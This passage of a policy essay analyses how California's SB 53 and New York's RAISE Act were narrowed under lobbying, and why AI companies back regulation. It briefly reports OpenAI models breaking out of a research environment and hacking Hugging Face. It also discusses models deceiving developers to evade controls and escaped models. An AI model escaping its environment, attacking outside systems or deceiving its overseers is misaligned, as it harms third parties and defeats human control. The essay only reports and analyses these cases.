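### A theft under the old and new wording

Suppose hackers copy a frontier model's weights on 1 March, and the developer finds out on 5 March. Nobody has been hurt. Under the July text, the developer has to tell the attorney general by 20 March. The attorney general can then pass the report to federal agencies, which may have time to find the thieves before they do much with the model.

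Under the September text, the developer does not have to report the theft to the state by 20 March. The thieves spend April removing the model's safeguards. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of a model can "train those away". In June, somebody uses the model to help make a poison, which injures ten people. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering that it has become one. But investigators first have to work out that an AI model helped to make the poison, and which model it was. If they never do, the state may never hear about the theft.

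The 24-hour rule for emergencies doesn't cover a theft that has not yet injured anybody. The rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and such a theft is not a critical safety incident. The developer could still call the FBI, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

A narrower rule than July's has some merit, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee who opened the wrong folder, and many trivial reports might make the serious ones harder to notice. But Wiener could have solved that problem by requiring reports of thefts that clearly raised the risk of mass harm, as SB 1047 had done.

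The amendments also narrowed the other kinds of critical safety incident. Developers no longer have to report that a model has crossed a danger threshold for the first time. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody, whereas in the July version property damage was enough. An escaped model that caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone might go unreported, because the separate category for catastrophes starts at $1 billion. Deception is the only category that still clearly covers events before any harm occurs. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to make it do so, and in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

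### Who can still blow the whistle

The new whistleblower clause leaves out most of the people who work on a frontier model. It does not protect outside testers hired to break a model's safeguards or engineers on the product team, all of whom the July text would have covered.

How much protection the engineer lost depends on what the engineer reports. California's Labor Code already protects employees who report violations of the law, and ignoring a safety framework violates SB 53, so an engineer who reports that should still be protected, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be. The outside tester is probably worse off in both cases, because the Labor Code rule protects employees.

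In a second article, the San Francisco Public Press went further and reported that the law mostly protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred. This seems to be a misreading. Most critical safety incidents do require harm, but that definition determines which employees the clause covers, not what they may report. Those employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, and such a danger can exist before anyone gets hurt. The danger must still be on the scale that the law counts as catastrophic.

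This clause also has the best public account of what companies wanted. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaked trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi defended the result as a balance between those concerns and public safety.

The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy backed earlier drafts of the bill but later criticised the final clause. Both were still on the privacy committee's list of supporters for the September hearing. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had appeared only late the week before.

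### Where the companies stood

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, it was the first large AI company to do so. Its lobbyist, Emily Pappas, registered the company's support in person at the hearing three days later.

Anthropic argued that the bill would turn practices the company already followed into law and hold its competitors to the same standard. It warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure as their models became more powerful. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also liked the bill's reliance on disclosure, which it contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

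This is a good argument for the bill, and it also suits Anthropic. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little more to do under a law that requires one, while a competitor without a framework has to write and publish one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that in December Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

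On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom rather than Wiener to ask for another way to comply. He proposed that California treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed either the European Union's code of practice for general AI models or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Transformer interpreted this as a request for an exemption, because the alternatives were looser. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's interest in harmonised rules disingenuous because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

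The final bill includes a clause, absent from the July text, that adopts a much narrower version of Lehane's idea. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet California's incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict. Neither the European code nor a private agreement with an agency qualifies. The letter may have prompted the clause, but no public evidence proves that it did.

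Google took no public position. Meta set up a political committee in California in August to fight AI regulation, but neither Meta nor any other frontier developer was on the privacy committee's September list of opponents. When Diane Dixon, a member of the privacy committee, asked Wiener why the large platforms had stayed out, he said he couldn't speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Transformer reported that companies were raising their objections mostly in Wiener's office, where they complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

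Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked Wiener for the amendments but publicly kept their "oppose unless amended" position. They still wanted a 60-day grace period, more time to investigate incidents, less frequent reports on internal models and no special whistleblower rules for AI.

They also objected to the revenue threshold, even though raising it was supposed to be a concession to the bill's opponents. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The governor's experts had made the same point. On 5 September, Wiener added lighter duties for smaller developers, which partly addressed this objection.

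In its letter, the Chamber of Progress objected to a $100 million threshold for training costs. No amendment to SB 53 could have met that objection, because the threshold was in SB 1047 and not in SB 53.

### What the dates show about the endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill ten days after amendments removed the audits and three days after the second round of cuts. These dates are little evidence that it was waiting for a weaker bill, because a company that wanted to know exactly what it was endorsing would have waited until about 8 September anyway. The Legislature was due to finish that week, and the text had to be public for 72 hours before the final vote.

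The endorsement itself is more informative, because Anthropic used it to name three ways lawmakers should strengthen the law later. Anthropic worried that the computing threshold could miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, disclosures that the recent amendments had simplified. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, though Wiener had removed the attorney general's power to do so from the bill a few days earlier.

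Anthropic probably did not ask for those two cuts, since it publicly asked lawmakers to reverse them. The $500 million threshold was also five times the figure in its July proposal. However, Anthropic's statement did not include requests for audits, wider whistleblower protection or reports of stolen weights, so we can't draw the same conclusion about those clauses.

One September amendment dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, and another exempted lawful activity by the federal government. Both resemble requests in Anthropic's letter about SB 1047. Anthropic may have made the same requests for SB 53, but other developers had the same reasons to want both changes. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said only that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", which could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting a clause.

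### Did lobbying gut the bill or get it signed?

The San Francisco Public Press concluded that lawmakers had weakened key provisions under intense lobbying. The strongest evidence for this is that the cuts together limited how the state could learn that a developer was ignoring its own framework. The state could have learned this from an auditor, an incident report or an insider. Within eight days, lawmakers removed the audits and greatly narrowed the other two sources. The state can still punish a developer for breaking its promises, but it is now less likely to find out before somebody gets hurt.

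There is less evidence about who was responsible. Mebust said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and confirmed that Wiener had talked to TechNet. Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which edit.

The governor's staff may have influenced the last amendments as much as any company did. At the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode AI described those amendments as the result of negotiations with "the Governor's admin and stakeholders". Legislators seem to have had little objection to the stricter July text. The privacy committee had approved it without any votes against it, and the Assembly passed the final version by 57 votes to 7. Wiener still had to win over Newsom, who had vetoed his last bill. If Newsom's office asked for the audits to be removed, it was rejecting part of the advice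 of Newsom's own experts, who had called for outside evaluation.

Wiener defended the final bill without explaining the cuts. He told the committee that it was "very light touch" and that companies were being asked to be open about safety commitments they had already made. He also argued that the reaction against the industry after a disaster would be much harsher than a modest law passed in advance. When reporters asked about the amendments after the vote, he said he couldn't recall many of the details. He called the whistleblower clause a bold new step because it protects people who report dangers that break no law. The San Francisco Public Press found, however, that aviation, car and railway workers already had such protection. His arguments support the view that SB 53 was better than no law, which few of its critics denied.

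Amodei answered more directly in December 2026, in the post where he also defended Anthropic's handling of SB 1047. According to 凤凰网's translation, he rejected the charge that Anthropic had backed a weak, diluted law. He said Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would support the bill or stay neutral. He added that Anthropic had made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning.

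Some of Amodei's account fits the public evidence. Anthropic asked for improvements when it endorsed the bill, and the July committee borrowed its revenue threshold. No large developer publicly campaigned for a veto of SB 53 the way OpenAI and Meta had campaigned against SB 1047. But the privacy committee's summary of the opposition in July, before any of the cuts, had named only trade associations, so the large companies might have stayed quiet without further concessions. Amodei did not name the company that Wiener needed or describe what was in the stronger draft, so outsiders can't check the most important part of his account.

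Amodei and the newspaper both think that Wiener weakened the bill because of pressure from industry, and they differ mainly on whether he had to. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a critic of SB 1047, gave Transformer an estimate that helps with this question. In the first week of September, after the audits were cut from the bill but before the second round of cuts was public, he put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month at roughly 75%.

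Suppose the bill had a 75% chance of becoming law as it stood, and the second round of cuts raised that to 95%. The cuts were worth making only if they preserved at least 79% of the bill's value (0.75 ÷ 0.95). Someone who thought that reports of stolen weights and protection for contractors made up a third of that value should have preferred to risk keeping them. But Ball was predicting whether some version of SB 53 would become law, and he may have expected Wiener to make more concessions. If the bill's chance without the cuts was only 40%, Wiener could have given up more than half of its value and still been right to make them.

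## A governor's power to demand a rewrite: New York's RAISE Act

In New York, the hardest bargaining over a bill can begin after both chambers have passed it, whereas California's legislators voted on SB 53 after Wiener had made his last concessions. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Six months later, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the wording of SB 53. She signed the bill only after its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, agreed to most of what she wanted.

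New York governors choose when to receive a bill, and this one reached Hochul only in December, as Berman and Oberfield note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). The sponsors therefore could not make her act sooner. They could not wait her out either, because the bill would have died by "pocket veto" if she had let the year end without acting, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

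Outsiders also see very little of this stage, because the governor's office can negotiate a chapter amendment without holding a hearing, listing who supports which change, or publishing drafts. A company has to persuade one office instead of majorities in two chambers. According to the San Francisco Public Press (2026), 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received backed the bill, but they supported a text that Hochul then crossed out.

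Waiting can also help a governor raise money. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported suspicions that Hochul had let the bill sit to get as much as possible from both sides, each of which held fundraisers for her. Her spokesperson said that donations did not affect her decisions.

### The bill that the legislature passed

Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies a draft in autumn 2024 and another that December. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that some of them engaged in detail, but that Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and later spent money trying to kill the bill.

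Lawmakers had weakened the bill before they voted on it. As introduced, it required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that amendments removed both, and that Bores's office thought existing labour law covered most of the whistleblower protections. The text passed in June contained neither provision, so Hochul did not remove them, although Cooley counts their removal among the changes in the later rewrite.

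The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A developer's safety plan had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", which gave the attorney general grounds to challenge a weak plan. Officials could ask to see the plan with almost no redactions. A developer could not release a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that ban.

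The Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticized it more mildly. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that he considered key definitions too broad or unclear and thought the bill posed a real risk to smaller companies. He also thought 72 hours was too little time to report an incident, and that companies would bury important reports under trivial ones. He worried that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and might not give developers a chance to fix a flawed plan first.

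Bores accused Clark of repeating the lobbyists' claims about start-ups. Bores said that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing, that courts save the largest fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He also thought that a right to fix violations before facing a penalty would make enforcement almost completely ineffective.

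Clark was right that the same $10 million cap applied to a late report and a reckless release, though the fine had to reflect the severity of the violation. His point about smaller companies was weaker, since few people would call a company that had spent $100 million on computing small. When he worried about trivial reports, he overlooked that the definition counted an event such as unauthorised access only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" that mass harm had become more likely.

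### Hochul's rewrite

On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent the sponsors a *redline*, a marked-up copy of the bill. Lapowsky first reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two anonymous sources who had reviewed the document. Hochul had replaced the bill's whole text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. Her version gave developers 15 days to report an incident and capped every fine at $1 million.

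Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed the rewrite and reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely. But Lapowsky's sources said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, which had preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's. If so, her office cared more about using an existing text than about giving the local industry the wording it preferred for each clause. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests that she probably chose SB 53 because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

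The sponsors had less than two weeks to respond. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it", and MultiState says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an apparent stalemate, in which Hochul treated her draft as a best offer and legislators could not accept such a weak bill. The sponsors then negotiated for additions to SB 53's text instead of trying to restore their own. The counter-offers are not public, so the best guide to what the sponsors won is the difference between Hochul's redline and the final law.

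Hochul signed the original June bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications". She said these would add 72-hour incident reports, among other things, although the bill already required them. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the sentence that made her signature conditional: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

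The sponsors introduced the "clarifications" in January as a second bill, which repealed the whole RAISE article and replaced it with one more than twice as long. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 on 28 January, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

In theory, the legislature had some leverage during those months, because the signed law would take effect after 90 days unless it was amended, and no rule required the legislature to pass the amendment. But Hochul negotiates so many bills this way that breaking one promise would have put many later bills at risk. The 90 days ran out before she signed the amendment, so going by the dates in the two texts, the original RAISE Act, including its ban on unsafe releases, was in force from 19 to 27 March.

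### What changed

| Clause | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue | Full duties above $500 million in revenue; lighter duties for other developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
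| Releasing unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| What counts as an incident | Critical harm, or an event such as stolen weights or failed controls that demonstrably raises the risk of it | Stolen weights or loss of control, if they cause death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Same as SB 53 |
| Reporting time | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
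| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to write further rules | None | Narrow | Broad, for a new state office |

Losing the release ban matters most when a developer's own tests go badly. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives expert help with a biological weapon and that the model's safeguards often fail. Releasing the model would probably have been illegal under the June text. The amended law allows the release if the developer publishes a summary of the results and its own safety framework permits it. A framework that rules out such releases is binding, because breaking it is a violation, but the developer writes the framework and can change it as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

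The new coverage threshold reduces some developers' duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be training large models but has no revenue. The June bill would have given it the same duties as Google if it had spent over $100 million on computing. The amended law gives it only the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents, and imposes fines only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

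Critics also complained that Hochul had deleted a clause on *knowledge distillation* (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one). "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said, referring to developers such as DeepSeek. The clause was weaker than this suggests. It counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million would have been exempt anyway.

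Some of the changes made the law stricter. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post written before Hochul signed the bill, noted that SB 53 counted harm to 50 people as catastrophic while RAISE required 100. The rewrite also added California's requirements that developers publish a report on each new model and provide confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers now have to disclose more than the June bill required, but New York has less power to reject their safety plans or stop a release.

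### What the sponsors kept

Bores and Gounardes presented the 72-hour deadline as one of their main wins, but it does little to restore early warning because the sponsors accepted California's definition of an incident. In the earlier example of a theft discovered on 5 March, the original June bill would have required a report by 8 March if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of mass harm. The amended law requires no report until somebody uses the stolen model and a person dies or gets hurt. If that happens in June, New York would get the report up to 12 days sooner than California, but about three months later than under the original bill.

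Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the clause on stolen weights to close a loophole in California's law. The newspaper attributes the reversal to 12 lines copied from SB 53. It slightly overstates the case when it says that companies now report only after harm, except for risks they can predict will be catastrophic. That exception is SB 53's category for deceptive models, and a developer can recognise such deception without predicting a particular disaster.

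The sponsors did keep a useful rule that the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore can't put off the report until it is certain. The sponsors also strengthened the framework requirement. City & State notes that developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" them. New York's wording may make it easier to show that a company has broken a commitment.

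The new office in the Department of Financial Services could prove to be the sponsors' most important gain. Large developers fund it through fees and must register with it and disclose their major owners before operating a frontier model in New York. The New York State Senate's amending bill lets the office consider further reporting and publication rules, including requirements that companies hand over their frameworks or more information after an incident. In California, comparable changes would generally need a new law.

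This power has limits. In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire and said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The existing law lets the office write rules to carry it out, and the other powers it spells out concern information. These powers would not easily cover a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, so that requirement might need another vote in the legislature.

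EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Large developers have to register by 1 January 2027.

### What the companies said afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it. Andrews reports that they told the New York Times it was good to have similar laws in two large state economies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called the combination of "the Empire State with the Golden State" a big step in the right direction, though he still preferred a single federal standard.

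Anthropic's warmer tone fits the changes to the text. Clark had objected to broad definitions and large fines, and the rewrite narrowed the definition of an incident and cut the maximum fines by at least 90%. He had also said there should ideally be one national rule, and two similar state laws came closer to that. But the law kept the 72-hour deadline he disliked and gave developers no general right to fix violations before facing a penalty. This comparison can't show whether Anthropic asked Hochul for any of the changes.

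The evidence about OpenAI is better. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published in May 2026, Lehane said that the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. He said both governors were sensitive to the risk that their states could lose some of the AI economy if the laws were strict. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the New York law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's.

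Lehane and Calvin both had reasons to exaggerate OpenAI's influence, since lobbyists like to take credit for laws and Calvin has fought the company over several bills. But they were on opposite sides and still agreed that OpenAI had worked through the governor. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered his decisions, and Hochul's office did not respond to Politico. Neither Lehane nor Calvin identified a clause in the New York law that OpenAI had written.

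### Was the deal worth making?

Bores said the sponsors had "moved it beyond SB 53" and proved that California's law was not a ceiling. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, which was a reasonable claim when California's law was the comparison, even though New York's lacked a whistleblower clause. But the law was much weaker than the bill the legislature had passed. Gounardes said as much in January, when he told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view", and he promised to try again.

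The largest American developers already had to follow SB 53, so copying it into New York law gave the public much less than passing the same rules would have given a country that had none. The critics' case therefore does not depend on whether SB 53 is a good law. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's first draft and vetoing the bill.

That was too harsh even for the first draft, because it gave New York's attorney general the power to punish violations that California might ignore. The final law added faster reporting, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that can write rules. A veto would have left New York with none of these. Whether the sponsors could have held out for more depends on whether Hochul would have vetoed a popular bill. Rejecting transparency rules like these would have been awkward for her after Newsom had signed similar ones.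 Transformer reported in October that insiders thought an outright veto unlikely.

### How one state's concessions reach the next

Wiener had narrowed SB 53's incident reports in September 2025, at the end of a long negotiation. Three months later, Hochul used the narrowed version as her opening offer. The San Francisco Public Press put the match between the copied provisions and California's text at about 95%. Under the narrowed version, a company doesn't have to report a stolen model until the theft has hurt someone. Nobody in New York had to argue publicly for that rule, because it came with the rest of the text. The sponsors then had to use their limited bargaining power to win back individual clauses.

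Starting from another state's law can also make a concession easier to defend. If Hochul had taken the June bill and deleted the release ban, she would have had to defend that deletion. Because she adopted SB 53 instead, she could say she was creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025) also praised the signed law for "reducing patchwork policy".

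Uniform rules save companies work when two states define catastrophe differently, because a company subject to both laws has to assess its models twice and may have to write two safety plans. The argument for uniformity is much weaker when one state simply demands more than the other. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and it can obey a New York ban on unsafe releases while following California's disclosure rules. Wanting uniform rules is also not a reason to prefer one state's text over the other's. California could have matched New York's stricter bill, though it would have had to amend a law that Newsom had just signed.

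OpenAI's version of this strategy, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism," is to persuade enough large states to copy one another that the result works like a national law. He told Politico that he had modelled it on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways because they did not let people sue over violations. Lapowsky points out that copying SB 53 adds less than copying a privacy law did. Even a weak privacy law gave a state's residents rights they did not have under other states' laws, while SB 53 already governs how developers behave wherever their users live.

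The text that companies want states to copy can also change. The "unified benchmark" that OpenAI welcomed in New York did not include audits. Seven months later, and nine days after Illinois enacted its audit requirement, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) listed independent audits among the core elements that other states should adopt. It also warned states against "policy creep", meaning additions beyond that core.

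## Why rival AI companies want different rules

By July 2026 OpenAI was asking more states to require independent audits, which cost money and may embarrass the company that pays for them. A company that simply wanted as little regulation as possible would not ask for this. Companies can have at least four reasons to support a rule that burdens them, and each reason would lead them to fight for different clauses.

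| Reason for support | What the company should want | What it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| The rule costs rivals more | Wide coverage, expensive procedures, strict rules for cheap substitutes | Exemptions for rivals, and costs that fall mainly on itself |
| The rule binds everyone, so caution no longer means falling behind | Coverage of every developer near the frontier, and penalties big enough to change behaviour | Gaps that let a strong competitor escape |
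| The rule only requires what the company already does | A text close to its own policies | Duties it does not yet perform |
| Support wins over customers, staff and officials | Public endorsements of popular bills, whatever their clauses | Expensive fights that few people notice |

### Industries that ask for regulation

The suspicion that companies want regulation for selfish reasons is much older than AI. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought industries would usually rather have barriers against new competitors than cash, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

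Industries also use the state to hold back substitutes. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where the average rail journey was longer and trucks were less of a threat. Limits were also looser in states with better roads, so concern about road damage mattered too. That is a reason to doubt Stigler's claim that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it, which an essay in ProMarket calls an overclaim.

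In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how people can support the same regulation for selfish and public-spirited reasons. He had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government and was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who like laws that close bars on Sundays because they can then sell more illegal alcohol. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds. The R Street Institute, a think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps explain why such laws pass, but it doesn't settle whether they are good, since Sunday drinking may be harmful even if bootleggers profit from the ban.

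*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs. A company that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money now for an uncertain gain later. Raising the competitor's costs can bring a gain immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. The paper notes that a compulsory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company behind it.

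### A market with two companies

The Cournot model, which economists usually use for markets with few sellers, shows how large the difference in costs has to be. Companies A and B sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs either company 10 to make. Each company chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given the other's output.

A's best output is then (100 − 2 × A's unit cost + B's unit cost) ÷ 3, and B's formula is the same with the two costs swapped. If both unit costs are 10, each company makes 30 units and the price is 40, so each earns 30 per unit and 900 in total. The table shows what happens when a rule raises their costs.

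| Extra cost per unit | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 for A, 8 for B | 43.3 | 982 | 642 |
| 5 for each | 43.3 | 803 | 803 |
| 5 for A, none for B | 41.7 | 711 | 1,003 |

A gains from the rule in the second row even though the rule raises its own costs, because B cuts its output and the price rises. For A to gain, B's extra cost must be more than twice A's. A rule that costs B only 50% more than it costs A would hurt both. Customers pay the same price in the second and third rows, so they could not tell from the price whether A had asked for the rule in order to hurt B.

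Unlike in this example, most of the costs of AI safety rules don't depend on sales. A developer has to write a safety framework and hire an auditor whether it has a million users or a billion. If that costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend less than a hundredth of 1% (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

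A rise in fixed costs can help a large company even when every company pays the same amount. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a company can profit from a rise that is as large for it as for its rivals, or larger, if the rise drives one of them out. In the example, a fixed cost of 100 would reduce each company's profit from 900 to 800. But a fixed cost of 950 would leave both companies with losses if both stayed. If B left the market, A could charge 55, sell 45 units and earn 2,025 before the fixed cost and 1,075 after it, which is more than the 900 it earned before the rule.

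This has happened in other industries, though the rules may still have been worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman pointed out that the American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer but led many smaller banks to leave the market (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022).

A testing delay can help or hurt the leading company, depending on which models must be tested. If every model needs a three-month test, a company that already sells a popular model keeps earning money from it, while a newcomer whose only model is untested earns nothing. But if only the most capable models need the test, the leader has to wait while its competitors catch up.

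In the model's last row, B is abroad and escapes the rule. A loses about a fifth of its profit and B gains. A company in A's position has good reason to oppose a rule that its foreign competitors can ignore. An American state may find it hard to enforce its law against a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its AI model.

### The race argument

A company may want a law to bind its rivals even if it doesn't want to hurt them. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The numbers below are made up, and higher numbers are better for the company.

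| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Now suppose a law takes 2 points from any developer that rushes. If its rival is careful, a company gets 3 by being careful and 2, rather than 4, by rushing. If its rival rushes, it gets 0 by being careful and −1 by rushing. Being careful is better in both cases, so both companies are careful, neither is penalised, and each gets 2 points more than before the law. A company in this position should support a law that restricts its own behaviour, and it should want penalties larger than the gain from rushing (1 point here).

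OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026. Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face. Its competitors were free to continue. Soon afterwards, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the letter cited intense competitive pressure and that its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing a letter takes little effort, but this one is hard to explain as an attempt by one company to harm another, because leading people from both signed it.

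The argument holds only if both companies think that careless releases could seriously hurt them. Otherwise, they would not be better off both being careful than both rushing. The law must also reach every serious competitor. If a third developer abroad can rush without penalty, the two careful companies may both fall behind.

The fines in current state laws do little on their own to change companies' incentives. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic, with revenue of $65 billion a year, takes in about every eight minutes. A fine that size would not deter a company that could gain a week on its competitors by breaking the law, though the company might fear the publicity or later lawsuits.

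### Existing habits and good publicity

Anthropic openly made this argument for SB 53, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies whose practices were already similar to its own. The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a more suspicious view, arguing that technology companies have strong incentives to frame problems so that the solution is a rule they are well placed to meet.

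Low compliance costs can't fully explain Anthropic's support, though. The other companies on its list would have had the same reason to endorse the bill, but The Decoder reported that none of them backed it openly. A company that already follows a rule has little reason to fight it or to spend time and goodwill getting it passed.

Reputation is one possible reason. A law-abiding image may help a company sell to banks and hospitals, and supporting safety laws may help a developer keep staff who worry about catastrophe. Amodei showed some concern for appearances when he told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". But an endorsement that pleases a state senator can hurt a company's reputation with the White House. In his December 2026 post, translated by 凤凰网, Amodei says that parts of the government treated Anthropic with hostility partly because of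 its push for regulation.

### The charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation came on 14 October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

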